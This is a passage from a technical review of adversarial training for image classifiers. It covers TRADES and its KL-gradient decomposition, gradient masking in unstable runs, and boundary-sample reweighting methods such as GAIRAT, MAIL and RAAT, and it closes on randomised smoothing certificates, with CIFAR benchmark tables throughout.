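| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.25% / 41.17% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 88.27% / 47.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 67.04% / 22.25% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 61.70% / 20.72% | 61.82% / 19.76% | 62.72% / 24.32% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

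Blocking the second path by itself lowered robust accuracy in two of the four settings and raised it slightly in the other two. Separate normalisation raised it in all four, by 1.5 to 6.1 points. Adding the block to separate normalisation mostly helped natural accuracy, which rose by about one point on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. So the gradient conflict seems to reduce natural accuracy more than robustness.

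Normalisation alone can greatly change a network's natural and robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues took a trained network with a natural accuracy of 87.93% and a robust accuracy of 52.13% under 20-step PGD, and switched it to the normalisation for unaltered images. Natural accuracy rose to 92.84% and robust accuracy fell to 1.98%, with every other weight unchanged.

The full method, AR-AT, has both changes and a few additions, including a small network that predicts the original's representation from the copy's. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.82% natural and 49.02% robust accuracy, against 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. With the larger WRN-34-10, the figures were 90.89% and 50.77% for AR-AT and 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES, so AR-AT was less robust. Averaging the weights over training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy to 54.03%, but the TRADES network's weights were not averaged.

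### The same changes applied to TRADES

Waseda and colleagues also found conflicting gradients in many layers of a network trained with TRADES itself, and they tried both changes on its KL penalty. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Implied boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 32.7% |
| Second path blocked | 80.90% | 49.93% | 31.0% |
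| Separate normalisation | 82.13% | 48.97% | 33.2% |
| Both changes | 85.62% | 48.58% | 37.0% |

They present the version with both changes as more accurate and more robust than TRADES. The gain in robust accuracy is 0.04 points, or four test images in 10,000, which is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs in AR-AT's own robust accuracy. The 4.4-point gain in natural accuracy is much too large to be due to chance. But boundary error rose by almost the same amount, so the network learned to label more images correctly but not to keep those labels under attack.

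Blocking only the second path gives the most robust version, but the same change lowered robust accuracy with the simple penalty on the same network and data. The comparison with TRADES does not isolate the effect of blocking, because the modified objective also includes an ordinary loss on the perturbed images and reverses the order of the two outputs in the KL divergence.

The idea may also explain why knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs, helps adversarial training. An earlier method, LBGAT, pulls the student's output on a perturbed image towards a separate teacher's output on the original. The penalty doesn't pull the teacher's output towards the output for an image the student got wrong, and the teacher has its own normalisation. LBGAT reached 85.50% natural and 49.26% robust accuracy in the same setting, close to TRADES with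 both changes. Waseda and colleagues take this as support for their account. Robustness also improved when they used separate networks for the two branches of their simple penalty.

### The two parts of the KL gradient

For the KL divergence, one can write down exactly what each path does to the class scores. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derived the two gradients. Let p be the probabilities and z the scores for the original image, and let q and z′ be those for the perturbed copy. The gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the copy's score for class j is

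qⱼ − pⱼ

This is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with p as a fixed target, and it moves only the copy's output. The gradient with respect to the original's score for class j is

Σₖ pⱼpₖ [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]

The bracket compares the gap between two class scores on the original with the same gap on the copy. The expression is the gradient of a weighted squared error,

¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]²

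if the weights pⱼpₖ and the copy's scores count as constants. Training with the KL divergence is therefore the same as training with the sum of this squared error, which moves only the original's output, and the cross-entropy, which moves only the copy's. Cui and colleagues call the sum the decoupled KL loss. Its value differs from that of the KL divergence, but its gradients are identical.

Suppose the first of two classes is correct, and the model outputs p = (0.9, 0.1) on the original input and q = (0.6, 0.4) on the perturbed copy. The gradient for the copy's first score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so training raises that score. The gap between the two scores is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 on the original and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 on the copy. The gradient for the original's first score is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.20 − 0.41) ≈ 0.16, so the penalty lowers that score about half as strongly as it raises the copy's.

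If the output for the original image were (0.99, 0.01) instead, the two gradients would be −0.39 and about 0.04. The harmful pull weakens as the network becomes confident, because the weight pⱼpₖ shrinks faster than the gap between the scores grows. The pull therefore matters most for images the network is still unsure about, and a task with many classes has more of these.

### Many classes and the symmetric penalty

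A large number of classes also makes the weights very uneven. Suppose a network gives one of a hundred classes a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 99, about 0.001 each. A pair that includes the top class has a weight of about 0.0009, and a pair of two other classes about 0.000001. Changes among the 99 then barely affect the squared error, even though an attack may raise any of them. If the network has picked the wrong class, the largest weights are on pairs that include that class.

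Cui and colleagues made three changes to the squared error and called the result the generalised KL (GKL) loss. They let the squared error move the copy's scores as well as the original's, which makes this part of the penalty symmetric. They raised each weight to the power 0.4, which in the example reduces the ratio between the two kinds of pair from about 890 to about 15. They also computed the weights from the average output for all images of the true class, so that one badly misjudged image can't distort its own weights.

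They added the changes one at a time to an improved version of TRADES on CIFAR-100. It included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training, and a radius that grew as training went on:

| Penalty | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
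| Squared error moves both outputs | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Weights raised to the power 0.4 | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The losses in the first two rows have the same gradients, so the differences of 0.33 and 0.09 points between those rows give a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, the symmetric gradient's gain of 0.22 points in robust accuracy is negligible. The flatter weights added 1.28 points of robust accuracy, which was most of the improvement. The class averages added 0.21 points of robust accuracy and 1.61 points of natural accuracy.

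Flatness itself may not have been responsible. Raising a number below one to the power 0.4 makes it larger, so the change also gave the squared error more weight in the penalty. When Cui and colleagues flattened the class-average weights further, with a power of 0.2, robust accuracy fell to 31.23%.

Symmetry made more difference in distillation, where the teacher's output is fixed and the original squared error has no effect. Letting the squared error change the student's scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.03% to 71.60%. Symmetry probably added so little in adversarial training because the squared error was already active there.

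In the fairest comparison, Cui and colleagues took someone else's training code for a method that uses millions of generated images, changed only the penalty, and averaged three runs. On CIFAR-100, the new penalty, GKL, raised natural accuracy from 72.58% to 73.65% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.83% to 39.37%. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16% and robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%. These robust accuracy gains of about half a point are fair evidence that GKL is slightly better in this setting, but they do little to support any particular explanation. Both datasets also contain only very small images.

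Cui and colleagues also report that GKL gives larger margins than TRADES for almost every class on CIFAR-100. They measure the margin as the average probability of the correct class minus the highest average probability of any other class. A larger margin of this kind shows that the network is more confident, but not that the boundary is further away. Across the ablation in the table, the implied boundary error rose from 32.6% with the KL divergence to 33.9% with GKL, so here too the improvement was in natural error.

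Waseda and colleagues block the pull on the original's output because they think it corrupts what the network has learned, whereas Cui and colleagues keep it and increase its weights. On CIFAR-100 with a WRN-34-10, AR-AT with weight averaging reached 72.37% natural and 27.31% robust accuracy, and GKL without generated images reached 65.76% and 31.91%. We would expect this difference if the pull trades accuracy for stability, but the training recipes differed in many other ways, so these figures don't establish that it does.

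### Runs that overstate their robustness

The TRADES penalty can also make a network look more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. One typical run had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

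Most of the second network's drop came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that searches at random without using gradients. That attack alone reduced the network's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its accuracy under PGD, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They varied the penalty weight β, the batch size (the number of images per update) and the learning rate (the size of each update), with ten runs for each combination:

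| Penalty weight β | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 unstable | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every run was unstable at β = 1, but only 2 of 50 were unstable at β = 6, the weight Zhang and colleagues used for their main result. The number of classes also mattered. With β = 1 and batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10 and all ten were unstable on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

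All these runs kept the learning rate constant. When the rate fell in steps, as in most published work, all three CIFAR-100 runs were stable at β = 3 and β = 6 but unstable at β = 1. The unstable runs had an average robust accuracy of 28.8% under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Researchers often save the network after every epoch and keep the version with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, as Li and colleagues did. This makes the problem worse because masking raises PGD accuracy. If a run masks its gradients for only a few epochs, researchers may still end up keeping a version from those epochs.

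### Detecting and repairing unstable runs

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used an existing measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much more loss an attack could still have gained when it stopped. If x̃ is the attack's final image and g the gradient of the loss there, then

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x̃ − x)·g

The first term is the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any allowed perturbation, and the second is the gain it predicts for the perturbation the attack found. For two pixels with ε = 0.03 and g = (10, −5), the first term is 0.45. If the attack has moved the pixels by (0.03, −0.03), the second term is also 0.45, so FOSC is 0 and the gradient predicts no further gain. If it has moved them by (0.03, 0.01), the second term is 0.25, so FOSC is 0.20 and the attack has stopped short of a better point.

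In an unstable run, FOSC jumped at epoch 102 while PGD accuracy barely changed. The gradients from successive attack steps also stopped pointing in similar directions, and the plotted loss surface was jagged. However, FOSC would not detect the other main kind of masking, because it is also close to zero when the gradient has almost vanished.

The instability seems to come from how TRADES searches for perturbations. At the start of the unstable phase, the gradient of the KL term spiked repeatedly while that of the ordinary loss stayed steady. In some epochs the network labelled the perturbed training images more accurately than the originals. This can happen because the search maximises the change in output, and a large change can move the output towards the right answer.

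Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the search with ordinary PGD against the true label while keeping the KL penalty. The instability almost disappeared. Robust accuracy was 24.2% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, but natural accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%. They suspect that TRADES shares the weakness of adversarial logit pairing, since both penalise differences between two outputs. Their experiment is evidence against that, because logit pairing also searches against the true label, and switching to that kind of search nearly eliminated the instability in TRADES.

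Some runs recovered without help. FOSC fell back to nearly zero just as accuracy on the training images dipped, perhaps because a difficult batch had caused an unusually large update. The proposed remedy imitates this:

1. Measure FOSC on held-out images after every epoch.
2. If it exceeds a set threshold, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, out of about 195.
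3. Never keep a version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

With this remedy, runs that had been unstable averaged 24.5% accuracy under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.6% and 12.9% without it. Natural accuracy was 52.9%, half a point below that of the stable runs. The third step alone might account for some of the improvement, since it discards the masked versions, but Li and colleagues did not test it separately.

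They also tried AWP, which is meant to smooth the loss surface. With it, all ten runs at β = 3 were unstable, compared with seven without it. AWP doesn't always have this effect, since the TRADES baseline of Cui and colleagues included it and still had 30.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That baseline used a larger network and a learning rate that fell during training.

Two years earlier, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) had found that PGD, AutoAttack and a new attack gave equivalent results on TRADES, and concluded that TRADES does not suffer from gradient masking. The two findings are compatible if the network tested in 2022 came from a stable training run, which is likely at the usual penalty weight.

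It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has reproduced the unstable runs, but the finding that the usual settings are mostly safe has independent support. Waseda and colleagues measured 23.60% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with TRADES's default settings, close to the 24.40% that Li and colleagues found at β = 6 with a falling learning rate.

The main doubt is therefore about TRADES networks that researchers trained with low penalty weights and tested only with PGD, such as those with β between 0.1 and 1 in the 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Masking is less common on CIFAR-10, the dataset they used. But if it affected those networks, their true boundary error was higher than reported, and raising β reduced it by more than the published figures suggest.

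## Whether inputs near the boundary should be pushed harder or more gently

Adversarial training and TRADES give every training image the same perturbation radius and the same weight in the loss, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Researchers disagree about how to treat boundary samples, which are images the network classifies correctly but that lie unusually close to the boundary. Some researchers give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. Others give them smaller perturbations because forcing the network to keep their labels across the full radius may complicate the boundary and reduce natural accuracy.

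### More weight for images that are easy to attack

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which is based on the claim that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image. Networks that fit every unaltered CIFAR-10 training image still mislabelled some perturbed ones after 100 epochs of adversarial training. As training goes on, a growing majority of images become hard to attack, and these dominate the updates. GAIRAT gives more weight to images whose predicted label an attack changes quickly.

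It estimates closeness to the boundary by counting PGD steps. Let κ be the number of steps, out of K, before which the network still labels the image correctly. With an optional shift set to zero, the weight is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(5 (1 − 2κ/K))]

Training rescales the weights within each batch, then minimises the average of w times the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. With K = 10, the weight is almost 1 at κ = 0, exactly 0.5 at κ = 5 and about 0.00005 at κ = 10. An image that is still classified correctly after all ten steps has about 1/22,000 of the weight of one that the network already mislabels. Training starts with equal weights because the distances mean little until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

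Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that the step count depends on the path the attack takes. For one image, ordinary PGD stalled at about the 14th step and had not flipped the label after 50, but a version with momentum and a better choice of step size flipped it at about the 15th. The count is also coarse, because its highest value, κ = 10, covers both images that are safe and images whose labels the attack only just failed to flip.

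Their method, MAIL, uses a probability margin instead. This is the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability, usually computed on the perturbed copy, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If m is this margin, the weight before rescaling is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(a (m − b)))

The weight can multiply the cross-entropy of adversarial training (MAIL-AT, with a = 10 and b = −0.5) or the KL penalty of TRADES (MAIL-TRADES, with a = 2 and b = 0). These settings give very different weights:

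| Probability margin of the perturbed copy | Weight in MAIL-AT | Weight in MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

MAIL-AT gives most of its weight to copies that the network confidently mislabels, and little to a copy that lands exactly on the boundary. In MAIL-TRADES, the largest possible weight is only about seven times the smallest.

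### What happened to GAIRAT's gain

In GAIRAT's main result, a WRN-32-10 trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 53.76% under 20 steps of PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for adversarial training. Its natural accuracy was only about one point lower.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network and changed the attack only by multiplying the class scores by a constant. Croce and Hein had already used this kind of rescaling against vanishing gradients. With a constant of 10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%, so the fair figure for that network is still 46.73%. GAIRAT had led by seven points and now trailed by almost three. More PGD steps would not have revealed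 this, because even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient masking and say that scaling restores the gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a larger gradient alone would not change the attack. More likely, scaling changes which classes the attack focuses on. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and three wrong classes have 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The gradient then weights the wrong classes in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises each ratio between probabilities to the tenth power, so the most probable wrong class gets more than 99% of the weight. This would help the attack against a network whose outputs are spread over many classes, as they may be if easily classified images had little influence on training.

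Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but Wang, Liu and colleagues did. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
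| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT is nearly six points better than adversarial training under PGD but more than eleven points worse under AutoAttack. MAIL-AT also gains six points under PGD and loses slightly under AutoAttack. The GAIRAT paper says in its conclusion that the method doesn't defend equally well against all attacks, but this understates the problem, since GAIRAT has no advantage over adversarial training under AutoAttack.

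The milder weights of MAIL-TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.2. On the larger WRN-32-10, robust accuracy rose by only 0.5 points and natural accuracy fell by 2.4. Raising the penalty weight in TRADES also tends to increase robust accuracy and reduce natural accuracy. MAIL-TRADES gives more weight to images whose output changes a lot, which probably increases the total penalty, so some of the gain may come from a stronger penalty rather than from emphasising the right images.

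### Perturbations that stop at the boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, adjust the length of the perturbation for each image instead of the weight. Let d(x) be the boundary distance of a correctly classified image. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to minimise

sum over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + a constant × sum over misclassified images of the ordinary loss

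An image further than d_max from the boundary adds nothing to the objective.

Differentiating d(x) is not straightforward because it is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues proved that a suitable gradient step on the loss at the nearest boundary point, x + δ*, increases d(x). If an update raises the correct class's score above its strongest rival's at that point, the network now labels the point correctly, so the boundary in that direction must lie further out. MMA therefore minimises the cross-entropy at x + δ* for correctly classified images with d(x) < d_max, and at x for misclassified ones.

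To find δ*, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run PGD with a fixed initial radius.
2. If the label changes, search by bisection back along the line towards the original image. If it doesn't, search further out along the same line, up to a maximum length.
3. Use the point where the label changes as x + δ*.

PGD may have chosen a poor direction, so the search can overestimate the boundary distance.

The theory also shows a weakness of adversarial training with a fixed radius ε. Training increases a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary if that distance is greater than ε, but only an upper bound if it is smaller, as for a boundary sample. For example, suppose an image's margin falls to zero at a perturbation of 1/255 and to −3 at 8/255. An update that raises the −3 to −2 reduces the training loss, but the boundary may stay at 1/255 or move closer to the image.

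*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measured this movement directly and introduced a training method based on it, DyART. For a small update, the boundary moves away from an image by approximately

change in margin at the nearest boundary point ÷ slope of the margin there

where the slope is the dual norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels. If the update raises the margin at that point by 0.01 and the slope is 2, the boundary moves 0.005 further away. A negative value means that it moves closer.

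In the experiment, adversarial training and DyART each made one update to the same pretrained network using the same batch of images, so the boundary distances were identical at the start. The boundary moved closer to a smaller share of the images within 8/255 of it under DyART than under adversarial training. Adversarial training thus moves the boundary towards some vulnerable images while moving it away from others, and DyART reduces this conflict by giving priority to the images closest to it. In full training runs, DyART had higher robust accuracy than GAIRAT and adversarial training at every radius tested, but lower natural accuracy than either.

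Friendly adversarial training is a simpler way to soften the attack: it stops the PGD search as soon as the label changes, or a few steps later. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, it gained more natural accuracy than it lost in robustness, compared with adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, natural accuracy rose from 84.86% to 87.97%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 44.90% to 43.90%. On the WRN-32-10, natural accuracy rose by 1.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by about 1.0.

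### HAT and excessive boundary distances

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) addresses the opposite problem, a boundary that training has pushed further away than necessary. *HALO* (2025) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describe how it works. HAT starts with the TRADES objective and adds a loss on a helper image, x + 2δ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation. The helper image's label is an ordinary, non-robust network's prediction at x + δ.

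Suppose that x shows a cat and the ordinary network classifies x + δ as a dog. The TRADES penalty still encourages the robust network to classify x + δ as a cat, but the helper term trains it to classify x + 2δ as a dog. The boundary should then lie between the two points. If the ordinary network still classifies x + δ as a cat, the helper's label for x + 2δ is also "cat" and the boundary can stay further from x. HAT therefore relies on the ordinary network's labels to indicate where another class begins, rather than estimating the distance to the boundary.

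*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT's natural accuracy as 84.90% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 49.08% with a ResNet-18. With a WRN-34-10, the figures are 86.12% and 51.75%. Natural accuracy is 3.7 points higher with the ResNet-18 and 1.8 points higher with the WRN-34-10 than in Waseda and colleagues' results for TRADES. Robust accuracy is half a point higher with the ResNet-18 and equal with the WRN-34-10. The training recipes differed, but the figures fit HAT's aim of regaining natural accuracy without giving up robustness.

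### Images that the network already gets wrong

The methods differ even more in how they treat misclassified images. GAIRAT and MAIL give them some of the largest weights, while MMA trains on them without any perturbation.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an experiment on this question that led to misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 87% of its training images correctly. Leaving the other 13% unperturbed during training reduced robustness sharply, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed reduced it only slightly.

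MART minimises the average of

−log q_y − log(1 − highest wrong probability in q) + β × KL(p ‖ q) × (1 − p_y)

Here p and q are the outputs on the original and perturbed images, and p_y and q_y are the probabilities they give the correct class. The first term is the cross-entropy of adversarial training, and the second lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. The last is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − p_y, which is 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and 0.8 when p_y is 0.2. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the original setting of β as 6.

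In the ResNet-18 comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, MART reached 82.28% natural accuracy and 48.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It was about as robust as TRADES but had lower natural accuracy. Adding MAIL's weights to MART lowered its robust accuracy to 47.20%.

Misclassified images may also deserve less attention. *A3T* (2022) attributes misclassification to nearby training images of another class, which prevent the network from fitting the misclassified image. It therefore perturbs copies of that image to lower their loss, so that the image has less influence on the boundary.

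### Shrinking the perturbations of boundary samples

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much boundary samples contribute to robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ε = 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed as MMA does. They defined a boundary sample as a correctly classified image that an attack can flip within a tenth of the radius, or 0.8/255. They then changed the perturbations of one group at a time:

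- For boundary samples, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and natural accuracy improved with an appropriate small perturbation.
- For all the other correctly classified images, they made the same two changes. Robust accuracy fell severely.

They conclude that fully perturbed boundary samples add little to robustness and complicate the boundary unnecessarily.

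The two groups probably differ greatly in size, which makes the contrast less informative than it looks. In the same paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a natural accuracy of 82.9% and a robust accuracy of 51.8% under ten PGD steps, so the attack flipped about 31 of every 100 test images. If those images' distances from the boundary were spread evenly up to 8/255, only about three would lie within 0.8/255. Training images may be distributed differently, but if the share is similar, the first change affects a few per cent of the data. The second change removes most of adversarial training, so one would expect robustness to collapse.

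A fairer control would change the perturbations of an equally small random sample of the other images. In MART's experiment, which came close to this, leaving 13% of the data unperturbed had only a slight effect when the network had classified those images correctly. The result for boundary samples might therefore hold for any small group of correctly classified images, but it is still evidence against GAIRAT's assumption that the images closest to the boundary matter most for robustness.

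### The full method and its results

Robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT) turns this finding into a training method. It runs an attack at ε/10 on each image. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, RAAT trains on a copy perturbed within the full radius ε. Otherwise, it trains on the weakly perturbed copy. The basic version treats images that were already misclassified like boundary samples, because they also have the wrong label after the weak attack.

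RAAT also adds an output-change penalty. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, perturbs both, and mixes the perturbed versions pixel by pixel in a random proportion. The penalty compares the network's output on this mixture with its outputs on the two unperturbed versions, mixed in the same proportion. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

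Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that this penalty acts on the second and higher derivatives of the network's output, which would make it similar in purpose to CURE. But they let the radius shrink to zero in their proof, so the result applies more to mixing two versions of an image than to an attack.

The closest comparison is Cons-AT, the method of *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. It penalises differences between the outputs on two perturbed versions of an image but does not shrink any perturbations. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

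| Data and network | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
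| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT is 0.5 to 1.3 points more robust than adversarial training in every row, and its natural accuracy is about the same or higher. Its gain in robust accuracy over Cons-AT is below 0.3 points in four of the six rows, which is close to the variation between runs. Its natural accuracy is lower than Cons-AT's in two rows. Most of the improvement over adversarial training could therefore come from the consistency penalty. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and report that each improved both natural and robust accuracy.

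Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method that averages the network's weights over training, raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5.

They also compare RAAT with published figures for GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and HAT, but the figures are too inconsistent to settle the dispute. On CIFAR-100, MAIL's robust accuracy is 22.44% in one of their tables and 16.70% in another, for a slightly different 18-layer network.

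The evidence for smaller perturbations is also narrow. The boundary-sample experiment used one network and one dataset, and all the images in the main results are small. Thresholds other than ε/10 gave different results on CIFAR-10, and the best value may depend on the number of classes.

### How far the two positions conflict

"Close" to the boundary covers a wider range of distances in GAIRAT than in the RAAT experiment. One PGD step in GAIRAT moves each pixel by 2/255, so the step count can barely distinguish between images 0.8/255 and 2/255 from the boundary. GAIRAT also gives substantial weight to images that fail only after several steps. The boundary samples in the RAAT experiment are thus a small part of the group that GAIRAT emphasises. A method could give more weight to images 4/255 or 6/255 from the boundary and still use smaller perturbations for those within 0.8/255.

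Weight and perturbation size are also separate settings. For example, if a full perturbation lowers an image's margin by 2 in a two-class linear classifier with the logistic loss, a boundary sample with a margin of 0.2 ends at −1.8, where the gradient of the loss with respect to its score has magnitude 0.86. With a tenth of the perturbation, the sample ends at 0 and the magnitude is 0.5. An image with a margin of 4 ends at 2 after a full perturbation, where the magnitude is 0.12. Even with the smaller perturbation, the boundary sample has about four times as much influence as the distant image. RAAT therefore pushes boundary samples less hard than adversarial training does, but not necessarily less hard than it pushes other images. MMA explicitly combines both ideas, using short perturbations for images near the boundary and ignoring images farther away than d_max.

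The measures of success differ too. GAIRAT aims for high robust accuracy at a single radius, MMA for a large average boundary distance, and HAT and RAAT for a better balance between natural and robust accuracy. Suppose training increases an image's boundary distance from 0.8/255 to 4/255. This raises MMA's average and makes a natural error on similar images less likely, but the image still counts as a failure at 8/255. That could explain why the perturbations of boundary samples affected natural accuracy more than robust accuracy in the RAAT experiment. Measuring robust accuracy at 1/255 or 2/255 as well would test this explanation.

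The disagreement is over whether to concentrate training on the images that are easiest to attack. The AutoAttack results count against the extreme weights of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, but not against mild weights, which helped TRADES on the smaller network. A direct test would take equal-sized groups of images at several distances from the boundary and vary their weight and perturbation size independently.

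## Randomised smoothing: stability around an input that can be proved

GAIRAT's lead over adversarial training disappeared when the attack changed, and any robust accuracy measured by attacking the model could also fall under a different attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this risk by proving that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form and improved on guarantees that other groups had proved.

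Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the perturbations the method protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the proved radii are below 2.

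### The certified radius

Let p be a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of normal draws fall below 1.28. R is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 it takes these values:

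| Majority share p | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

An image with p = 0.6 easily keeps its label if nobody alters it, but it may lie close to the smoothed classifier's boundary and gets almost no guarantee. A change of length 0.13, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by about half a brightness step.

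For two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The winning label must keep more than half of the moved cloud.
2. The only known fact about the network is that this label has at least a share p of the original cloud. So we look for the network that fits this fact and loses the most votes when the cloud moves.
3. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that this worst network is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The wrong label occupies the far side, where the cloud is heading.
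4. For this network, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the winning label has a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
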